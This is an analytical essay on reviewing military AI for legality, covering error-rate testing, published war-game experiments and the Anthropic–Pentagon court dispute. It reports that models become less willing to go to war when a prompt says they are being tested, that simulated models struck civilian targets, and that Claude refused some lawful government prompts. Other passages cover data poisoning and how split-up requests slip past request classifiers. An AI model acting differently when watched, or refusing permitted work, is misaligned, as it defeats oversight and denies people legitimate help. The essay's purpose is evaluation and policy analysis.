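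Developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. A model might correctly pick out military lorries in thousands of photographs because it recognises the vehicles, or because every military lorry in the test happened to be on a muddy road. The test score would be perfect either way, but in the second case the model would mistake a farmer's lorry on a muddy road for a military one. Buchan says that compliance without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

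A model may also fail in conditions that were rare or missing in its training data. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable terrain in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can restrict the vehicle to conditions in which it did well. Such a restriction is harder to write for a language model, because the relevant conditions include the dialect of an intercepted phone call, the way a clerk formats reports, and the phrasing of an officer's question.

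Enemies will try to cause failures. They could alter a school bus so that image-recognition software mistakes it for a military transport. They could also plant misleading text on the internet, where developers collect much of their training data, or leave a false document for troops to capture and feed to the model. Random trials are a poor test for such attacks, since an enemy who finds one trick that works will use it repeatedly.

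Unlike missiles, language models may behave differently when something suggests that they are being tested. Chupilkin had 20 models play a national leader and judge 32 possible wars, which differed in the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. All 20 became less willing to fight when the prompt included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average willingness of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

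The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. This was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian deaths for 12 models with it. A reviewer who saw only the answers given with the sentence might conclude that most of the models put civilians first, although in ordinary use they put more weight on winning.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and few real tests are so obviously tests. Reviewers can reduce the risk by using real past requests, entered through the same screen officers use. They should also repeat some trials with and without hints that the model is being tested, to see whether the answers change.

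Goussac and Liivoja wrote for the Lieber Institute in 2025 that suppliers hold much of the evidence reviewers need, and that contracts and trade secrets can stop them from sharing it. They also compared buying AI to buying a service rather than a product, because the supplier keeps changing it after the sale. Reviewers also need to know what officers ask the AI in classified work, and only the military has that information. Anthropic could not see the prompts that the Pentagon sent to Claude, so it could not have tested the model on them.

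### How many trials a low error rate takes

Suppose a reviewer will approve the building-listing model only if it labels fewer than one in 1,000 civilian buildings as military. Testers show it civilian buildings chosen at random from the area where the army will fight and count the mistakes.

If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the model would get any one building right with probability 0.999, and would get *n* buildings right in a row with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 1,000 buildings that comes to about 37%, so a perfect score on 1,000 trials is weak evidence. The probability falls to 5% at 2,995 trials. After about 3,000 trials without a mistake, the reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. (As a shortcut, divide three by the error rate to get the number of trials.)

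Even a very good model can fail this test. A model that averages one mistake in 10,000 trials has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000. If it makes exactly one, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same confidence.

The number of trials needed grows quickly when an army has several uses for a model and updates it every month. The table is based on the assumptions that each combination of model, version and use needs its own 3,000 trials and that no model makes a mistake.

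| What the army tests | Trials |
|---|---|
| One version in one use | 3,000 |
| One version in five uses | 15,000 |
| Monthly versions in five uses, for a year | 180,000 |
| The same for three suppliers' models | 540,000 |

Even 180,000 trials would leave some risk of approving a bad version. The trials are divided among 60 tests, one for each of 12 versions in each of five uses, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a model whose error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If all 60 combinations had that error rate, about three would pass by chance. To keep the chance of even one such mistake in the year below 5%, the army would need about 7,100 trials per test, or roughly 425,000 in total.

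Establishing what each building really was, so that the model's answers can be checked, takes much more work than running the model this often. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per case, 15,000 cases take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people. As Boulanin notes, people who label military data may need security clearances and military expertise, and a clearance can take months.

The Pentagon could afford 31 analysts. It could also reuse the cases for later versions if no supplier had trained its model on them. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out testing at the pace Hegseth wants, but the cases and the staff have to be ready before a new model comes out. An army that started collecting cases on the day of release would probably not finish within 30 days.

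All these figures depend on assumptions that are harder to meet in a war. The trials must be independent, and 3,000 photographs of the same 30 buildings count as much closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. The cases must also resemble those the model will be used on, so results from villages do not carry over to a city. Each case must have a clear right answer, as "Is this a school?" does, but careful lawyers can disagree on "Would the civilian harm be excessive?" The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, whether a strike hits an empty shed or a full hospital.

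Published experiments are much smaller. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Thirty runs can reveal a large difference between prompts in English and Japanese, but 30 runs without a failure would only show that the error rate was probably below about 10%.

### Experiments on models and the law of war

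The most direct published test of how models choose targets over the course of a war is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025). It ran 90 simulated wars, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

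All three models chose to strike civilian targets in some of the simulations. The last column of the table assumes that every country used all its actions, which makes 252 choices per simulation.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | About 14 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | About 6 |
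| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | About 4 |

A model can thus make the right choice more than 99% of the time and still attack civilians in one war out of six. Drinkall also used records of real attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A reviewer who asked each model a single question would have missed this increase.

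The simulations exaggerate some of the danger. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack, and Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models. People in war games also make choices they would never make in a real war. However, the list described the targets, so the models did not choose the hospital or the camp because they misread a blurry photograph.

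These models are now several generations old. No one seems to have rerun Drinkall's simulations on newer ones, but other researchers have tested newer models in different ways. In January and February 2026, Li and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They based 136 scenarios on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and included legal problems such as human shields and protected cultural sites. Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, which a panel of three language models used to judge the answers.

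Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. The three small models scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that often failed to mention legal constraints also tended to break them, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from overlooking the law rather than knowingly breaking it. They also found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. An army that switched this reasoning off to get faster answers might therefore be making a material change.

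These scores came from three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) that were also among the models tested. Gemini, which was not a judge, scored higher than DeepSeek, so the judges did not simply rank themselves highest. Still, all three might have overlooked the same legal problem both when answering and when judging. The benchmark is also too small to establish high reliability. If each scenario counted as one trial, even a perfect score on all 136 would only show an error rate below about 1 in 46.

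Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude only 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. This inconsistency gives some support to the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier's model might unexpectedly block lawful work. But a model with "minimal refusal rates" would not necessarily comply with the law.

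Models do better when they only have to know the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military rules, and the reported average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question is about when an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The correct option restates the rule on proportionality, so a model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a real case. Some questions have nothing to do with combat, such as one about officials handling a general's financial disclosure. Most of the models were small or old, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku were among the newest.

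In August 2026, Chupilkin tested the newest models used in these experiments, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but asked about starting wars rather than choosing targets. None of the experiments tested a complete product such as Maven, with its own data, instructions and human analysts, so their results are no basis for approving or rejecting what the Pentagon uses. They are good evidence that models differ, that a model can state a rule correctly and still break it, and that small technical changes can matter. A reviewer could also use their methods to test the real product.

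### Ways to adapt the review

A reviewer could approve one version of a model for one use, instead of the model in general. The approval would name the version, its level of compression, the system prompt, the connected tools and the conditions in which the army may use it. If any of these changed, the approval would lapse until somebody checked the change.

A review works only if the model version stays fixed. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they host without telling customers, and so recorded which model and provider produced each of the study's 12,800 answers. An army could require its supplier to freeze a version, or it could run its own copy.

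Freezing versions need not conflict with the 30-day target, because Hegseth did not expressly order the military to retire old models. The military could use the new model on day 30 to schedule supplies and write software, and keep the older, tested version for targeting until the new one passes its tests. But the old version may make more mistakes or have security flaws that the supplier has already fixed in the new one. Reviewers would have to weigh those problems against the unknown risks of the new version, and speed up the tests if the old one was clearly worse.

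The army would do much of the checking with automatic regression tests, which software engineers use to find out whether an update has broken something that used to work. It would keep a fixed set of cases with known answers, run every new version on them overnight, and compare the results with those of the approved version. If the new version mislabelled no more schools than the approved version, and its other results stayed within limits the lawyers had set in advance, it could go into service without a full review. Otherwise, the lawyers would treat the change as material.

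Such tests can find only the kinds of failure their designers thought to include. A new model might get all the old cases right and still fail against a new enemy trick. Suppliers might also train their models on the cases, deliberately or by accident, so the army should keep some cases secret and replace others regularly. Where the answers need judgement, the army could use other models as judges, as Li and colleagues did, but people should check a sample, and no model should judge its own answers.

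Monitoring a model in service can reveal failures that tests miss. If analysts checked 100 randomly chosen target proposals a day against the original reports, they would have 3,000 results after a month. They would also see whether officers had started asking the model for things nobody had approved. Someone would need the authority to suspend the model if the error rate rose.

But monitoring finds mistakes only after the model has made them, and it may miss some. If a strike destroys a house and nobody investigates, the army may never learn that the model chose the wrong building. If the Pentagon keeps open its offices for investigating civilian deaths, they could help identify some of these mistakes.

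Reviewers also need information from suppliers. A contract could require the supplier to announce changes in advance, describe each version's known weaknesses, share relevant test results, and explain where its training data came from. It could protect trade secrets by letting only cleared reviewers see them. In return, the military could give the supplier examples of failures from classified work, or let the supplier's cleared employees study them on a secure network.

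A lawful-use clause provides none of this, because it limits what the customer may do without requiring the supplier to disclose anything. The Pentagon could still ask for disclosure. Hegseth has made fast delivery a criterion for choosing suppliers, and he could make disclosure one too without giving suppliers any say over military operations.

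## Limits beyond legality and the objections to them

Disclosure would help the people who review a model, but it would not satisfy a supplier that wants to rule out a lawful use. The Pentagon objects to any such limit, regardless of what it forbids. In March 2026 it formally excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company kept two of these limits.

### The case for legality alone

Voters choose the government but not software companies. In posts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced, President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and his appointees, and Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, and Congress can change a bad law, but nobody outside Anthropic can change its usage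 policy.

A person can accept this argument without admiring the Trump administration. If a supplier with large sales in China forbade the Pentagon to use its model to plan the defence of Taiwan, many people who supported Anthropic's two prohibitions would be appalled, even though both companies would be using the same power.

A supplier's limit could also fail troops during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the company wanted "an operational veto". He warned that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Hegseth said troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

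Suppose 60 drones are flying towards a US base at night. Officers can't approve 60 shots one at a time, so they want a model to assign the interceptors by itself. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" was probably not meant to stop this. But if a crewed helicopter is flying among the drones, an interceptor could kill people, and the ban might apply. An officer with 90 seconds to act doesn't have time to ask the model's developer whether it does.

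Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complained that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.) Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a company taking that business while keeping such control.

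The Pentagon also buys from many companies. If each of the eight suppliers on its classified networks set four prohibitions, staff would have to follow 32, perhaps with several definitions of "surveillance". A program like Maven can use more than one company's model to answer a question, so engineers would have to apply the strictest policy to everything or sort the questions by supplier. The rules would change whenever the Pentagon replaced a model. Military lawyers already know the law of war, and it is the same for every supplier.

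The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two prohibitions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But it would still have had to argue with a supplier about borderline cases, and other suppliers might then have asked for their own prohibitions.

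### Refusing a sale and giving an order

A company does not take command of the army by declining to sell it something. In her March 2026 preliminary injunction, Judge Rita Lin noted that everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could drop Claude and look for a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. In the Taiwan example, the Pentagon would buy from another company and the first would lose the sale.

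This reply works only while the buyer has alternatives. It is a good reply with eight suppliers on the classified networks. But if only one company had a model that could do some essential job, or if all eight adopted the same prohibition, the usage policy would be much closer to a law that nobody had voted for.

The democratic argument also equates the Pentagon with the whole elected government. Congress has not voted to let the military profile Americans from purchased records. It has mostly left the question to executive branch lawyers, who often answer it in secret. Amodei thinks that AI can in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". That is a respectable reason for a company to refuse a use, even one that an elected government wants. Anthropic did not demand that the government keep buying from it, and this concern would have been a poor reason to do so.

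The fear of a shutdown in mid-battle had very little basis, because Anthropic cannot access a model it has delivered. To change the model, according to the evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or switch it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

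The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Any supplier could do this, including one that had accepted a lawful-use clause.

The officer with 90 seconds has a more serious complaint, because she may want to honour the contract but not know what it means. The two sides could have dealt with most such cases in the text. Directive 3000.09 already exempts from its senior review some weapons that defend bases against incoming missiles, and a contract could have copied that exemption. A few unforeseen cases would remain, as they do under the law of war, which also requires officers to judge hard cases quickly.

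The complaint about workability is fair when a usage policy is long or vague, but it is weak when applied to two prohibitions that the Pentagon had worked under for about two years while the company's government customers praised Claude. The Pentagon was planning to use Claude much more widely, though, so those two years don't prove that the prohibitions would have remained workable.

### A model its maker considers unfit

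Anthropic's best argument was about reliability and had little to do with who should govern. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing the military.

Crane manufacturers do something similar. A manufacturer marks a crane for five tonnes because it knows the load at which the steel bends, and the builder may not. It isn't claiming authority over the building site by doing so.

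Anthropic and the Pentagon have different evidence about how Claude behaves, so either could miss a danger that was obvious to the other. Before the Pentagon approves a version of Claude, it tests the model on prompts that imitate its own work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The Pentagon has also seen the model handle classified reports. Anthropic has seen it fail in training and in millions of ordinary conversations.

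A Pentagon lawyer could answer that a model's known unreliability justifies a warning, not a prohibition. A crane manufacturer states a load limit, and the builder decides what to do with it. Armies also use equipment that would be too dangerous in peacetime, because waiting for something better can get people killed. If Anthropic knows that Claude confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles in the rain, it could hand over the test results and let a general weigh them.

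But a warning protects people only if the buyer takes it seriously, and Hegseth has told his department that moving too slowly is the greater risk. The people in the ambulance also have no say in the decision. A manufacturer that expects its product to kill bystanders has some responsibility for selling it, even with a warning label.

A temporary prohibition would fit the reliability argument better than a permanent one. The contract could forbid the use until the model reached an agreed error rate in tests that both sides accepted. The supplier would then have to show that its objection really was about reliability. The Pentagon would know what it had to do to get the use it wanted, and nobody would have to call the supplier during a battle. Anthropic would have little reason to object to the principle, since Amodei has not ruled out autonomous weapons permanently.

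Reliability is a much weaker reason for banning mass surveillance. Anthropic did raise one reliability concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But fixing that fault would make Claude better at surveillance, and people who fear the surveillance would not feel any safer. The company's main reason was that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That is an argument about what the law should be, and a software company has no special authority on that question. Congress ought to settle it, though Anthropic may decline to take part until it does.

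### Who can see a breach, and who can lift the limit

A prohibition in a contract is only one way of going beyond existing law. The alternatives differ a good deal in who controls them.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can see a breach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's prohibition in a contract | Supplier and Pentagon, by agreement | The Pentagon, and the supplier if someone tells it | Both by agreement, or the Pentagon by changing supplier |
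| Refusals trained into the model | Supplier | Anyone who tests the model | Supplier, by training another version |
| Classifiers and cleared staff | Supplier, as far as the contract allows | Supplier, for requests that pass through its own systems | Supplier, or the Pentagon by renegotiating or changing supplier |
| US statute | Congress and the president | Officials, inspectors general and congressional committees, and sometimes courts | Congress and the president, or a court that strikes it down |
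| Treaty | The states that join | Other states, if the treaty gives them a way to check | Any member state for itself, if it withdraws |

OpenAI relies heavily on the technical safeguards in its cloud-only deployment. In such a system, an officer's request goes to the supplier's servers, where a classifier scores it. The classifier is usually a smaller model trained to recognise certain kinds of request. If the score is high enough, the software can block the request or pass it to an employee with a security clearance. Otherwise the main model answers, and a second classifier may check the answer before the officer sees it.

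A classifier assesses only the text it is given, which may look harmless. An analyst who asks for a summary of one man's public posts could be vetting a job applicant. If a program sends the same request about 200,000 people, each request still looks ordinary, so the supplier has to monitor the pattern of requests over days or weeks. The supplier also can't see how an answer is used after it leaves the cloud. A list of buildings produced as an intelligence summary could be used as a drone's target list an hour later.

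Supplying a model only through the cloud hinders its use in some autonomous weapons, since a drone that depends on a distant server stops getting answers when the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working satellite connection could send a picture to the cloud and, within a few seconds, get back an instruction to fire.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the phrase seems too harsh for software that can block requests. It is a fairer criticism of the idea that keeping a model in the cloud keeps it out of weapons.

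Unlike a contractual promise alone, technical safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. A refusal that would delay a public health official for a week could do far more damage in a military operations centre.

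#### Statutes

A law passed by Congress completely answers the democratic objection and applies to every supplier at once. Nobody would have to renegotiate contracts that allow "any lawful use", because that clause would stop covering a use once Congress banned it.

Congress has occasionally moved in this direction. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never did. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many records they would otherwise need a court order to get.

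The pending Senate defence bill would write parts of Directive 3000.09's testing rules into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. But the bill would not ban autonomous weapons, and the executive branch would still interpret the law.

#### International rules

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

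The decision therefore does not change what a lawful-use clause permits today. Even if the experts finish on time and governments choose a treaty, it will bind only the states that join, and the United States did not join the treaty on anti-personnel mines. A non-binding text might still influence Pentagon policy or give a supplier a credible definition to copy into a contract. Rules on autonomous weapons would not cover surveillance, and might not cover a model that proposes targets for a person to approve.

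Statutes and treaties are better limits than a company's terms in most respects, but they are slow to adopt. A supplier that objects to a use in 2026 can restrict it only through its contract and its software, and two courts have now considered what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to drop those restrictions.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two different statutes on 3 March 2026. Challenges to the newer statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

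| | US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
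| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

Lin read the first statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to begin by arguing about the contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps required by Congress and its own regulations. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence must write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

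The timing also cast doubt on the official reasons. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael did not finish the four-page memorandum justifying it until the following Monday. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft. Lin found this inconsistent with a belief that Anthropic was hostile, and concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle the government to punish critics.

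Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, gave the Pentagon more room. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

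On that reading, the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had ample evidence. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

The two courts described the facts quite differently on this point. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two prohibitions in the Pentagon's version of Claude. The refusals she discussed came from the commercial version the disease agency was using. Amodei had also told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The majority's general point still holds, since a supplier that trains refusals into one model could train them into the next. But there was little evidence that Anthropic's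 two prohibitions had interfered with military work.

#### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. At the argument in May she had said that "for the life of me" she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Law & Crime. Her dissent, which CCIA quotes, concluded that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract does neither. (One summary of the D.C. Circuit case reports that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition, which reverses her position.)

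Henderson also pointed out that if "manipulate" needs no bad motive, as the majority reads it, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The risk then becomes a certainty, because the contractor has announced that it will enforce them.

The wording partly supports each side. Lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which favours Henderson. But the list also includes "extract data" without mentioning malice, and in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements describe different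 threats. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because it is hard to believe that Congress used a law about sabotaged equipment to settle disputes over licence terms.

#### Speech or a contract term

The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by the wording of the statutes. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the government had done so.

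Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority relied on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025, although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term on 26 February.

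This is good evidence that the Pentagon didn't act because of Anthropic's general views. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon didn't act because of Anthropic's criticism of it. Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same public statement, so the dates can't show which of the two the Pentagon was reacting to. Michael's memorandum lists both Anthropic's insistence on terms "beyond what is in the law" and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as things that raised the risk.

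The courts also applied different tests of motive. Lin required only that speech had been a substantial motive, and then the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The majority required Anthropic to prove that speech had caused the exclusion. That difference can decide a case in which the government had two motives. Lin was also judging much broader measures, including Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. These measures are harder to explain as a disagreement about one contract.

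### What a supplier can still insist on

Neither court questioned that a supplier may still refuse to sell a model for all lawful uses, or that the Pentagon may still refuse to buy it. The parties disputed what else the government may do, and the D.C. Circuit's decision makes a refusal much more expensive for the supplier. Under section 4713, the Pentagon can also exclude a company as a subcontractor, so it cannot supply its models through firms like Palantir. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers.

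The government's lawyers conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors all commercial activity with Anthropic, as he had first announced. Wiley's *ICYMI* reports that they also told Lin the designation under the older statute would not stop a military contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. A supplier can therefore lose its military business over a usage policy and keep its other business, though some customers may leave anyway. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries after the announcement.

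The majority's reasoning is, if anything, more threatening to technical safeguards than to contract terms. A classifier that blocks a lawful request controls how the product operates, which a contractual promise does not, and so it "denies" a function in the majority's sense of the word. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but claims full discretion over its safety software. If that software started blocking something the Pentagon badly wanted, the Pentagon could try to use the same statute against OpenAI. Hegseth would have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary for national security and that nothing less drastic was reasonably available, which would be awkward to say of a safeguard he had agreed to. That might not stop him, since he had also lived with Anthropic's limits for a year.

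Unpredictability is an even broader ground. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the argument in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are true of every large language model, including those that replaced Claude. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box.

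Judging by these rulings, a supplier that wants limits beyond legality does best to put them in the contract at the start, in words the Pentagon has approved, and to tie them to test results where it can. It faces the most danger if it demands a new limit, or refuses to drop an old one, after the military has come to depend on its model. If it stayed silent in public, a dispute would be less likely to escalate, but voters and Congress would lose a warning from people who understand the model.

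The rulings may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Such requests rarely succeed. The exclusion has stayed in force because the court refused in April to suspend it. The government had also appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, agrees with Lin about Anthropic's speech, the Supreme Court may have to choose between the two circuits' views.

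Neither court had to decide whether the uses that Anthropic prohibited are lawful. The judges also did not decide whether a supplier can sue to stop a use that its contract forbids, because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its terms and nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking them.
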